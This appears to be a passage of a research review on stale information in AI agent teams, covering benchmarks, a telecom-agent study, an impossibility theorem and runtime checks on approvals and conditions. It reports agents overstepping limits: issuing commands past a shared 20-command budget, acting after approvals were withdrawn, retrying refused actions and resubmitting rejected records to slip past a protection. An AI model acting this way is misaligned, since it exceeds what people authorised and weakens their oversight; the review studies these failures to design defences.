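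When Li and colleagues stopped MemTX from following links forward to withdraw dependent records, success in the main test fell by about 11 percentage points. Replacing the separate treatment of each record type changed the result by at most one case. Most of the benefit therefore came from following the links, though the researchers also designed the test cases around the failures MemTX addresses.

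In one group of cases, an agent copied private information into a shared summary without declaring where it came from, and then acted on the summary. MemTX and every other method failed all of these cases with every model, because the software had no link to follow. Since agents' own accounts of what they used are unreliable, a system that depends on them will probably have such gaps in practice too.

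In another failure, MemTX correctly rejected an outdated record that arrived after a newer one, but the agent then resubmitted it in a new transaction. Because that transaction had started after the newer record, MemTX no longer treated the outdated one as late. It compared the authority of the two sources instead, which can favour the old value. With three of the five models, resubmission defeated the protection in every method.

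### Can models trace the consequences unaided?

A capable model might work out what a change affects without recorded links. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 scenarios about a single assistant's memory of its user. The benchmark covers the step that recorded links are meant to replace, but it doesn't involve teams or handoffs.

In one example, a user says that they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. They never say that they have stopped cycling. Chao and colleagues probe each scenario with three kinds of question:

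- A direct question asks whether the user still cycles to work.
- A question with a false premise asks for a bike maintenance plan, since the user rides every day.
- An open request asks for a commuting plan for the week.

In half of the scenarios, the new information concerns the same subject as the old, as when someone who lived in Seattle sets up utilities in Portland. In the other half, a change in one subject affects another, as the leg affects the commute. The relevant remarks are in histories of up to 150,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

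| System | Same subject: direct / false premise / open | Cascading: direct / false premise / open | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 30 / 71 | 69 / 14 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 4 / 39 | 42 / 3.5 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 2 / 29 | 9 / 2 / 17 | 15.7 |
| CUPMem with GPT-4o-mini | 91 / 78 / 32 | 89 / 75 / 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, was the best of nine models without added memory software. It usually recognised an outdated fact when asked directly, but often accepted the same fact when a question presupposed it. Handoffs often contain such presuppositions. For example, an instruction to finish the Yjs integration presupposes that the choice of Yjs still stands.

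Nearly every system did worse on cascading changes, but some of the expected inferences are debatable. In one of the paper's examples, a user who lived in Portland mentions that dry heat has driven a bark scorpion into their boot, and the assistant is supposed to conclude that the user has moved.

Systems didn't always use the new information they found. LightMem, the best existing memory system tested, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct and false-premise questions. But when that evidence first arrived and LightMem found the old entry, it classified the entry as needing an update in only 3.3% of cases. Both versions stayed in memory, and the old one usually ranked first.

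CUPMem, the researchers' own prototype, looks for consequences as soon as new information arrives. It searches the areas of the user's life that a change might affect and uses a language model to judge whether each old entry is still valid. With GPT-4o-mini, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from rejecting outdated facts. On open requests it scored only 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro. These requests require the assistant, for example, both to recognize that the user can't cycle and to suggest another way to get to work.

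### Faulty records behind correct answers

A team that checks only whether its current answer is right can overlook an outdated record. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, using medical cases and disaster reports. They divided the facts among several agents, gave one agent misleading evidence, and added false statements to the information all the agents shared.

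On average across seven models and three settings, teams answered the question correctly 64.7% of the time but scored 43.1% for the accuracy of their shared record. They identified the misled agent in 14.3% of cases. Often the question didn't depend on the false statements. These statements appeared in 14% to 19% of explanations for correct decisions and in 61% to 72% of explanations for wrong ones.

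Wan and colleagues tested what happens when agents reuse such a record. They took 100 medical cases in which the team had answered correctly but left false information in the record, then asked for a broader plan covering diagnosis, treatment and next steps. In 43 cases, the plan was inconsistent with one based on the correct record. Some of these differences might have arisen by chance, since a model can write different plans from the same facts.

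The false statements were never true, so the experiment doesn't measure staleness. But an outdated statement could stay hidden in the same way. If the shop's agents left the old threshold in a shared summary, every answer about an order worth 200 would still be right, and nobody would notice the mistake until a smaller order came in.

Wan and colleagues' remedy, ReGround, has the agents resolve conflicts in their evidence and remove unsupported statements from the shared record before they answer. In one medical setting, it raised GPT-5's score for the record from 33% to 79% but raised correct decisions only from 86% to 89%, so a developer who measured only decisions would have seen little reason to use it.

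Repairing everything at once can also waste work, since agents may never use some of the records again. *When Evidence Changes* found that when the records were short, having an agent reread the current versions cost less than any of the memory systems in its comparison. Rereading works for source records such as the shop's file, but not for conclusions an agent has already drawn from an old version.

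## A telecom agent whose completed change is undone

An agent's record of its own finished work can also go out of date. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) had an AI agent serve customers of a simulated phone company and undid some of the agent's completed changes without telling it. With ordinary safety checks, the agent scored 0.07 out of 1 on these tasks because it carried on as if its changes were still in place.

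Locks, version checks and plan checks protect an action only until it takes effect. In this case the agent's change had already taken effect correctly, and the agent had planned no further steps in which such a check would run.

### Changes during a customer's call

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, introduced telecom tasks in which the agent and the customer can both act. The agent can change the carrier's records, for example by resuming a suspended line. A second model plays the customer, who can change settings on the phone. Heng built 12 new tasks from seven of the originals by adding one of three kinds of change partway through:

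- A fact in the carrier's records changes after the agent has read it.
- An action that the rules allowed becomes forbidden.
- A step that the agent has completed stops holding, for example because the carrier's system reverses it.

The same model, GPT-6 Sol, handled the calls under three conditions. In the first, it had only the standard tools. In the second, software checked each change to the carrier's records against three policy rules, using the records as they stood at that moment. The third added two protections. The software rejected a change if a fact it depended on had changed since the agent read it (validation at commit). It also monitored completed changes and sent the agent one notice if any of them was no longer in effect.

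Each new task ran five times per condition, for 180 episodes. Another 42 episodes used the original tasks unchanged, for a total of 222. Before the scored runs, Heng recorded a prediction of which tasks the ordinary checks would handle. Each cell below gives the failures among the episodes where the added change occurred, followed by the average score from the benchmark's own grader.

| Added change | Standard tools | Checks on current records | Read validation and monitor |
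|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a policy rule (7 tasks) | 14 of 34; 0.63 | 0 of 35; 0.86 | 0 of 34; 0.86 |
| Price or bill changes after the agent quotes it (2 tasks) | 10 of 10; 0.70 | 10 of 10; 1.00 | 0 of 10; 1.00 |
| Completed change is undone (3 tasks) | 15 of 15; 0.00 | 14 of 15; 0.07 | 0 of 15; 1.00 |
| None (7 tasks) | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ordinary checks were enough when the change broke a rule. For example, if a customer's contract ended during the call, a check of the current records stopped the agent from resuming the line.

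They did not help with the outdated prices. In all ten episodes, the agent quoted an amount, the amount changed, and the agent went ahead with the old figure. The current records allowed every one of these actions, so to detect the problem, the software would have needed a record of what the agent had read earlier. The benchmark's grader also missed the problem and gave these episodes full marks.

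The last column shows zero for actions based on outdated prices because the check rejects exactly those actions. The agent's response is more informative. After one rejection, it read the new amount, quoted it to the customer and finished the task.

The result for undone changes is stronger evidence because the score could rise only if the agent acted on the notice. The agent did so in all 15 episodes, redoing a line activation, a roaming change or a purchase of extra data. In the Concord experiment, agents often ignored an alert that a file had changed, but an agent has less to work out from a notice that a finished job has been undone than from the name of a modified file. Still, with only 15 episodes, the true failure rate could be as high as about 18%.

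The added protections rejected no correct action in the unchanged tasks. In tasks with an added change, conversations took 44 messages instead of 51.

Three of the 12 tasks worked poorly as tests. In two, the agent looked up the changed fact again on its own, so the change never misled it. In the third, a payment failed and agents in every condition passed the customer to a human, which the scoring counted as a failure. Because of that one task, the best score in the first row is 0.86, or six sevenths.

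Heng, the paper's only author, works at Tote AI and designed the theory, the added changes and the protections. The study measures what the protections do when such failures occur, not how often carriers' systems undo a change in practice. Heng names measuring that rate as the next step.

### Two situations that look the same

Heng uses a theorem to explain why better reasoning alone would not have saved the agent. Suppose a customer buys 2 GB of extra data, the agent adds it, and the customer later asks whether everything is settled. There are two possibilities:

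- The data is still on the account. The agent should close the case, because adding the data again would charge the customer twice.
- The system has undone the purchase. The agent should add the data again, because closing the case would leave the customer without it.

In both situations, the agent's context contains the same confirmation that the purchase succeeded. The agent therefore makes the same decision from that context in both, and is wrong in one of them.

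In symbols, let x be a situation, Ω(x) what the agent observes in it, and C(x) the set of actions that are valid in it. When the agent observes o, it can guarantee a valid action if and only if at least one action is valid in every situation that produces o:

⋂ C(x) ≠ ∅, taken over all x with Ω(x) = o

The proof has two parts.

1. Suppose some action is valid in every situation that produces o. The agent can take that action whenever it observes o, and it will be right whichever situation it is in.
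2. Suppose instead that the agent has a method that is always right. The method works only from o, so it picks the same action a in every situation that produces o. Since a is right in each of them, it belongs to every C(x), and therefore to their intersection.

In the example, C(x) contains only "close the case" in one situation and only "add the data" in the other. The two sets have no action in common, so no method can guarantee the right choice.

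Choosing at random doesn't guarantee a valid action either. Suppose k situations look the same to the agent and no action is valid in more than one of them. The probabilities that the agent picks a valid action in each situation add up to at most 1, so the smallest is at most 1/k. An agent that picks evenly among k actions, one valid in each situation, has exactly a 1/k chance of being right in any of them.

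A hint can raise this limit. With a hint of b bits, the agent can sort the k situations into at most 2ᵇ groups, so the largest group contains at least k/2ᵇ situations, rounded up. If ten situations look alike, one bit raises the best guaranteed success rate from 10% to 20%, three bits raise it to 50%, and four bits raise it to 100%.

Heng places the argument in a tradition that includes the two generals problem, where what a group can do depends on what its members know. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026), published two months earlier, makes nearly the same argument about an agent whose request gets no reply. The server may have done nothing, or it may have carried out the request and its reply may have been lost. If the request was a payment, repeating it could charge someone twice, and giving up could leave a bill unpaid.

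Wang describes two solutions. The tool can show which situation applies, for example by reporting the status of a request, or the developer can make one action safe in both situations. If the carrier's tool added the 2 GB only when the data was missing from the account, the agent could call it without knowing whether the system had undone the purchase.

Wang tested such changes by varying the tools while keeping the task, failure and model fixed. Across models from three families, tools with explicit rules about effects and repeats reduced duplicate actions by 56.9 percentage points. Checks on the outcome reduced wrong final reports by 27.8 points on average, though their benefit varied greatly between models.

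### Stronger models, more agents and voting

A stronger model with the same context can't guarantee a correct answer either, but it can guess well if it knows how rarely purchases are undone. If carriers undo one purchase in 10,000, an agent that always assumes its purchase still stands will be right 9,999 times out of 10,000. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on how often the rare situation occurs and how much harm a wrong guess does.

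The theorem also applies only when the deciding fact is missing. When Guo and colleagues gave models a log containing every update, the models still picked old values. A better model could avoid this kind of failure because everything it needs is in its context.

Adding agents helps only if one of them can check whether the data is still there and passes on what it finds. A second agent that reads the same purchase confirmation can't tell. Even if a teammate has seen that the data is gone, the agent handling the call has to decide from its own context until the teammate tells it. A manager agent also has to rely on its own context, which may contain only summaries. Voting among several answers drawn from the same context doesn't solve the problem, since all of them lack the same fact.

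Dividing work among agents can even create the problem. In one of Heng's tests, agents decided which terms from different vocabularies meant the same thing. A chain of matches that each looked reasonable could equate two distinct terms from the same vocabulary. A single agent that saw all the candidates left no such conflict in 40 tasks. When separate agents each saw only one pair of vocabularies, their merged results contained a conflict in nine of the 40. A check on the whole network found all nine, but the repairs also removed some correct matches.

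### A revision log with one hidden event

Heng tested the limit directly by giving GPT-6 Sol logs of 60 events, in which three teams changed, reverted and reapplied a shared setting, and asking it to name the current version. The last event could be any of three operations, each leading to a different version. Heng showed this event in half of the tests and blacked it out in the other half, where a guess among the three versions had a one-in-three chance of being right. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 40 tasks.

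| Condition | Last event visible | Last event hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 40 | 12 |
| Medium reasoning effort | 40 | 17 |
| High reasoning effort | 40 | 14 |
| A planner and a verifier | 40 | 13 |
| Majority vote of five answers | 40 | 13 of 39 |
| A search tool that can't show the event | 40 | 13 |
| A search tool that can show the event | 40 | 40 |
| One sentence naming the current version | 40 | 40 |

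Guessing would produce about 13 correct answers, and no condition that hid the event did significantly better. The theorem already implies that none could reliably beat guessing, so these scores mainly confirm that Heng built the test properly. The perfect scores show that the model could do the task whenever it had the deciding fact.

The model could evidently tell that something was missing. When it answered alone, its stated confidence fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45, and when it had a tool that could show the event, it read the event in all 40 runs. In the telecom calls, by contrast, the agent's context contained a successful tool result and nothing to suggest that it should look again.

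A companion study repeated the test with 80 new logs on two Claude models. Both answered all 80 correctly when a sentence named the current version. Without that sentence, Claude Opus 5.5 got 13 to 21 right, depending on the condition, and Claude Haiku 5.5 got 0 to 6, both below the about 27 expected from guessing. In 76 of the 80 tasks, Haiku named the version from just before the hidden event, as if the event had changed nothing. The last event in these logs always changed the version, so that answer was always wrong.

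Outside a test, an agent that assumes the last known state still holds is usually right, because most facts don't change between steps.

### A source that changes without changing its value

The theorem applies to software checkers as well as to agents. If valid and invalid work look the same to a checker, it can't reliably accept one and reject the other. Heng tested this with a small simulated data pipeline that used no language model. Each of eight sources fed a cleaned table, the table fed a fitted result, and the result fed a figure in a report.

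One source changed before the software planned its work, so the plan included recalculating everything that depended on it. After the planning, someone reissued a second source with its value unchanged, as happens when a manager approves a document again. The table, result and figure based on the second source then cited a superseded revision, although every number in them was right.

| Check before commit | Cases in which outdated work got through |
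|---|---|
| Each item is well formed and readable | 8 of 8 |
| Recalculate what depends on the source known to have changed | 8 of 8 |
| Reread all sources and compare the recorded revisions | 0 of 8 |
| Heng's full runtime | 0 of 8 |

The first check failed because it examined only the items, which were well formed. Comparing their values wouldn't have helped, since the fresh and outdated figures were the same. The second check followed dependencies correctly but used the list of changes known at planning time, which had gone stale. The two successful checks compared the revisions each item came from, much as PlanFence does for plans.

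Heng counts any figure from a superseded revision as unsafe, so the eight failures follow from the definition. Concord compares contents, so it would not treat the old reading as stale. The right answer depends on whether the new revision matters to the task, since many version changes are harmless.

Heng's general-purpose runtime did no better here than an ordinary dependency checker. It also had no advantage over a simpler method in a test based on equations for designing a supersonic jet, where Heng revised the design after the first of four linked calculations had run. Mixing old and new results put the aircraft's range off by up to 0.9%. Restarting whenever the design's version number changed gave a consistent result in all 40 cases, and the runtime matched it exactly. A developer whose data already has version numbers may therefore need only to restart when they change.

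However, a version check covers only the items someone chose to track. Suppose the online shop starts charging for shipping on all furniture, regardless of the order's value. The threshold's version hasn't changed, but the type of product now matters, and no agent has recorded it. Heng simulated 200 projects whose rules changed two or three times. With a fixed list of tracked fields, the software either accepted 3,961 invalid actions or blocked 2,618 valid ones. Revising the list after each rule change avoided both kinds of error, with 28% of the overhead of tracking every field.

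### A budget that every agent could see

Supplying the missing fact is sometimes not enough. Heng gave a programming task from TeamBench to a planner, an executor and a verifier, which shared a limit of 20 commands. Each variation ran five times.

| How the software handled the limit | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|
| Left it to the agents | 5 of 5 |
| Showed every agent the live count | 4 of 5 |
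| Let the agents look up the live count | 4 of 5 |
| Refused the 21st command | 0 of 5 |
| Stopped the team at 15 commands | 0 of 5 |
| Gave the executor 14 commands and the verifier 6 | 0 of 5 |

Showing the count reduced the typical number of commands from 70 to 29, still well over the limit. Refusing further commands held the team to 20 without reducing its average progress. The teams with separate quotas made the most progress, but five runs are too few to rank the methods, and they differed in other ways too.

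Heng relates this to a general result about shared budgets. If two agents both see that 10 units are left and each spends 6, each decision is valid on its own, but the total is 12. Each agent's reading of the budget goes stale when the other spends, so careful agents can exceed a limit when they act at the same moment.

But it doesn't fully explain a typical total of 29, which probably means that agents kept issuing commands after the count reached 20. They had the information they needed to stop, so a model that follows limits more reliably might have done so. The experiment supports enforcing a limit in software, but it does not show that better models would fail the same way.

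Enforcement failed in an earlier version of the test because the software counted entries in a log that a script kept, while the limit applied to the commands the agents issued. The software worked as designed, but teams still issued between 22 and 57 commands.

### When looking again is enough

The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to an agent that can look up the customer's account. The lookup is safe whether or not the data is there, and the agent can tell from the result which situation it is in. Heng proves more generally that tools solve the problem if and only if some series of lookups sorts the possible situations into groups, each with an action that is valid throughout the group.

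The agent in the telecom calls could have found that its change had been undone by reading the account again, but it had no reason to do so. Similarly, Nakayashiki's agents followed a withdrawn ban without opening its source.

Checking a source again is enough only if the source shows the difference. A search tool that returned only the teams' notes didn't help with the revision logs, and rereading a number can't reveal that someone has reissued it unchanged. With the outdated prices, checking again would have been enough, because the agent still had the amount it had quoted in its context and could have compared it with the current price.

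The agent also has to check at the right time. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes checks that read the current state after an action and report whether its intended effect is true, false or unknown. The checks change nothing, so the agent can safely repeat them. They need the "unknown" result because some systems take time to show an update. Reporting a delayed update as a failure could lead the agent to buy the data a second time.

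In Heng's experiment, a check right after the purchase would have passed, because the change was reversed later. A final check before the end of the call would probably have caught the reversal. Heng didn't test an agent told to do this, so the scores of 0.07 and 1.00 don't show that continuous monitoring is better than one well-timed check.

If the agent takes another action after the lookup, it still needs to use a conditional write where the store supports one. If it can't do the lookup, it can ask a person, as long as the task allows the delay.

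A final lookup can't catch a reversal that happens an hour after the call. To catch one, software has to keep checking after the agent has finished, and the developer has to decide how long it should check and whom it should notify.

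## Checks that tell harmless changes from dangerous ones

A version check stops an agent after any change to an item it has read, even a harmless one. Most of the changes in Khan's tests of an editing agent were harmless. A runtime can instead check the facts that make the action safe. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* compares these approaches with a test system called ShiftGuard.

### Three checks on one snapshot

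Suppose an agent reads version 17 of the record for a snapshot, a saved copy of some data. The record shows that the snapshot has passed validation, that nobody has promoted it yet, and that policy allows the promotion. The agent proposes to promote the snapshot for wider use, but something changes before the promotion takes effect. The table shows how three checks respond.

| Change | Has anything changed anywhere? | Has this record's version changed? | Does the safety condition still hold? |
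|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails (record moves to version 18) | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit field changes (record moves to version 18) | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Someone writes an unrelated note (record stays at 17) | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

Only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe. The first check compares a single counter for the whole system, and the second compares the version of the snapshot's record. The third is a conditional write that promotes the snapshot only if it is still validated, unpromoted, permitted and intact, regardless of the counter or version.

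### What each check blocked

ShiftGuard covers sixteen operations, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and granting someone a role. Each harmful change has a harmless counterpart. The researchers collected 3,456 proposed actions from three small models and replayed the same proposals under every check, so any difference in outcome comes from the check.

They also ran the operations on the PostgreSQL database. A second program made its change at the worst moment, just before the agent's write, and separate software judged the result from the database's log. The table covers 3,520 scripted trials per check, in which the proposed action was always right for the state the agent had seen. Of these, 1,600 had a harmful change, 1,600 had a harmless one and 320 had none.

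| Check | Unsafe writes (all trials) | Harmless changes blocked | Safe completions (all trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check, then an unconditional write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Any change anywhere | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version of the record | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Safety condition | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

Safe completions include trials where the other program had already produced the right result and the check only stopped the agent from acting again. On the models' frozen proposals, the last three checks ranked in the same order, with safe completion rates of 34.1%, 41.7% and 73.3%.

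These figures depend largely on which cases the researchers chose. The version check blocked 80% of harmless changes because 80% of them altered the record it monitored. In a further test, up to 16 programs made changes at random times. At the highest load, the version check's false alarms rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts as the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%. When 70% of changes were harmless, agents safely completed 77.8% of attempts with the condition check, 33.5% with the version check and 3.5% with the check for any change. A version check suits records that seldom change for unrelated reasons.

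The separate check failed in every harmful scripted trial because the change always came after the check. With random timing, its unsafe-write rate was at most 0.2%. Speed isn't a reason to choose one of the safer options over the other, since the condition check typically took 0.19 milliseconds and the version check 0.10 milliseconds.

How often agents leave a gap between check and action depends on their tasks. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 tasks that needed at least two tool calls, such as reading a calendar and then booking a meeting. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something that could have changed since an earlier one. Of GPT-4o's runs, 12% contained such a gap, and combining three remedies reduced this to 8%. One remedy joined two tool calls into a single operation, which shortened the gap from about 1.8 seconds to 0.08 seconds. However, software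 that looked for risky pairs of calls found at most a quarter of them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, calls *Mind the Gap* the first dedicated study of the problem in such agents and cites later work that found it in ten open-source browser agents. These studies counted opportunities for failure and did not measure actual harm.

Like staleness checks, general safety rules can raise false alarms. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), they flagged 36 of 123 harmless recorded runs.

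### A version number the model gets wrong

ShiftGuard also tested a version check in which each proposal included the version the model expected, and the database compared it with the current one. This check let through unsafe writes for 4.9% of the frozen proposals. When the runtime instead supplied the version it had recorded during the read, there were no unsafe writes.

Suppose the model reads version 17 of a snapshot's record but writes 18 in its proposal. The snapshot then fails validation, which updates its record to version 18. The numbers now match, so the database promotes the snapshot even though it failed validation. The runtime logged version 17, and the database would have rejected the promotion if it had checked that number instead.

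In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini gave a different version number from the one it had seen, and it accounted for all the unsafe writes in the main set. In a separate set, Llama-3.2-3B gave a different number in 36.5% of its proposals, and 14.8% of its proposals led to unsafe writes. None of the Qwen and Gemma models did so in more than 1.1% of proposals. Stronger models would probably copy the number correctly too, but the runtime already has it, so there is little reason to ask a model for it.

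### Confidence as a warning

The models also stated how confident they were in each proposal. This was almost useless as a warning, because 87% of the proposals fell in the top tenth of the confidence scale. The four small models scored between 0.40 and 0.57 on how well their confidence separated safe proposals from unsafe ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, scored 0.53 and 0.49. Without a check, 41.7% of the 31-billion-parameter model's proposals led to unsafe writes, the same rate as most of the small models. As with Heng's phone agent, nothing in the models' context indicated the change, so they had no reason to be less confident.

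The researchers ran only open models, locally and in compressed form, and most had eight billion parameters or fewer. This matters little for comparing the checks, since a check gives the same result whichever model proposed the action, but it matters more for how agents behave after a refusal.

In one experiment, a change had made an action unsafe, and agents retried it less often when the refusal was more specific. Agents told only that the version had changed, and shown a possibly outdated copy of the record, retried in 48.2% of cases. With the current record, they retried in 26.6%. The rate fell to 5.2% when the refusal also said that a safety condition had failed, and to 1.6% when it named the condition. That last drop was smaller than the five points the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. The runtime still checked every retry.

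### Hazards that nobody wrote down

The condition check's main weakness is that it covers only the facts in the condition. The researchers prepared five hazards outside the declared conditions and ran each 20 times. The check missed all five every time.

| What happened before the action | Version check | Condition check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone promoted a newer snapshot | Blocks | Misses |
| The approval for granting a role expired | Blocks | Misses |
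| Another replacement of the same password or key began | Blocks | Misses |
| A program started using a file due for deletion | Misses | Misses |
| The quota for extra workers ran out | Misses | Misses |

The version check stopped the first three changes because each altered the record that the agent had read. Reacting to any change in that record causes false alarms, but it also catches dangers that nobody anticipated, as long as they show up there. The last two changes were in other tables, which neither check covered.

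Adding the missing fact to a check isn't always enough. The researchers changed the check for deleting a file so that it also required that no program was using the file. This worked when the program had already registered its use. But when the registration was still in progress, the database checked the state from before the registration and deleted the file in all 100 trials. The researchers fixed this by making both the deleting program and the one registering its use lock the file's record first, which raised the typical deletion time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. The fix works only if every program that registers a use takes the same lock.

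They also tested the check by deliberately removing or altering its clauses. It missed every case of withdrawn permission when the policy clause was removed or read the policy from an outdated cache, so a check against staleness can itself rely on stale data. Without the clause on the item's status, it missed 81% of the cases in which the agent had read an old state. Removing only the integrity clause did no harm, because another clause caught the same cases.

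### Who writes the conditions

In ShiftGuard the researchers wrote the conditions, and in most current systems that job falls to developers. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, a team at Huawei and Xi'an Jiaotong University, show what it involves with a refund of £80. An agent has proposed the refund under a limit of £100 and is waiting for approval. Their system, ATR, has a response for each of these changes:

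| Change while the refund waits | Response |
|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Update the name and continue |
| The limit falls to £90 | Continue |
| A correction shows that the product had no defect | Plan again |
| The limit falls to £50 | Block |
| Another worker pays the refund | Block |

Every change alters a version, which the paper calls a version conflict. The last three are also decision conflicts because they remove the justification for the refund. ATR records which facts each condition uses, so it can recheck only the affected conditions after a change.

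In 210,000 test runs, ATR always gave the response that the developers had specified. A simpler system that made a new plan after any version change also made one in all 84,000 runs where the change was harmless. However, the runs repeated only 15 cases, with rules that the researchers had written themselves. When they randomly left out 1%, 5% or 10% of the links between facts and decisions, ATR wrongly allowed about the same percentage of unsafe actions, because it had no second check to catch dangers missed when a link was absent.

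Writing conditions by hand becomes impractical with hundreds of tools, and the conditions go out of date as the tools change. In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) had language models infer each tool's conditions from its documentation and records of its use, then used them to decide which tools an agent could see at each step. Agents completed 98% of tasks with conditions inferred by Claude Opus 4.8 and 99% with the correct conditions. However, the 100 tools were synthetic, and each model could choose only from a fixed list of facts, which is easier than finding out which facts matter.

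Written company policies are harder to turn into checks. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a model turn airline and retail policies into rules that software could enforce. Automatic checks found structural defects in 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules. In one case, the instruction to authenticate a customer before any action became a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. That included the two lookup tools the agent needed for authentication, so no conversation could start.

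Other rules were well formed but did the wrong thing. One blocked 95.9% of the calls to a tool in runs that had completed their tasks. Yu and colleagues caught it by replaying the rule over old transcripts, and developers could use the same test to find staleness conditions that are too strict. A rule that is too weak is harder to spot because it causes no visible trouble until something goes wrong. One rule was weaker than the policy clause it came from and let through a calendar entry it should have stopped. A much larger model also wrote defective rules, including six out of 91 that relied on information their tools don't accept.

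*Beyond Postconditions* (2025) found that, in ordinary software, the preconditions language models infer for functions generally match what the developers intended and reduce false alarms in automatic verification. A pipeline developer could have a model draft the conditions and test them on past runs, and keep a version check for actions where a missed danger would do more harm than a false alarm.

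### An approval that someone has withdrawn

A version check on the item an agent is changing can miss a revoked approval. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that prepares to deploy software based on a single approval, which the approver then withdraws. The approval and the software have different owners, and withdrawing the approval doesn't change the software, its destination or its specification. The version check therefore passes, and the deployment goes ahead without permission.

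Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about approval flaws that the vendors of Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code have since fixed. In five, an approval remained in force after something it depended on had changed. For example, OpenClaw would run an approved script even after someone had rewritten it. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval had never covered. Because 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, they don't show how common the problem is in other products.

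Santos-Grueiro tested five models on tasks in which an approval, or a condition it depended on, changed partway through. The instructions allowed the models to act only while both the approval and the condition still held. The table shows how many of 36 runs ended in an unauthorised action. For Claude Fable 5, it counts only the runs the model answered, because Anthropic's safety filters blocked the others.

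| Model | No notice | Notice of the change | Tool for checking the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

The three strongest models almost always obeyed a notice. Most of Qwen's remaining failures came from runs where it sent the action together with the preparatory step, before a notice could reach it. The status tool helped only agents that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet in 12.

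A notice can't help if the approval is withdrawn after the agent's last step, so the service carrying out the action must also check the approval. In a coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet had to fix bugs and publish the result, but someone silently revoked their approval before they published. When the service checked only the version, the agents published to the live system in all 12 runs. When it also checked the approval as part of the write, they never published to the live system. In 11 of the 12 runs with this added check, the agent then published to a separately approved test area, which its instructions named as the fallback.

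Checking an approval against the item it covers is simple if one service can see both. When they are in different services, an agent can check both and still act on an approval that someone revoked just after the check. ShiftGuard found this failure in every trial where permission disappeared between the check and the write.

Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, in which the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact action. The service that performs the write uses up the permit as part of that write. This stopped every unauthorised action in the tests of separate services. But revoking the approval after the permit is issued may not stop the action, because the permit can remain valid until it expires. A shorter lifetime reduces that risk but causes more valid permits to expire unused.

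Checks also need to confirm that the facts behind an approval belong together. Suppose a still-valid approval covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves on to version 8, and someone approves a change to that version but then withdraws the approval. A check that tests separately for a valid approval and a current version could combine the version 7 approval with version 8, even though no valid approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro's software rejects this combination, which has so far appeared only in constructed tests.

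Checks on approvals can raise false alarms too. In one test, each approval applied to a whole version of a ticket, so an edit to a field the agent had never read cancelled the approval, causing three or four needless refusals per model. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* (2026) describes a system in which people approve the effect of an action instead. The system tries out the action without committing it, shows the person what would change, and checks just before execution that the effect is no broader than that. When people approved a tool, a session or a set of arguments, 7.8% of 1,377 proposals had broader effects than they had agreed to, compared with none when they approved the effect. Locking the state that the person had seen was equally safe, but it also blocked harmless actions.
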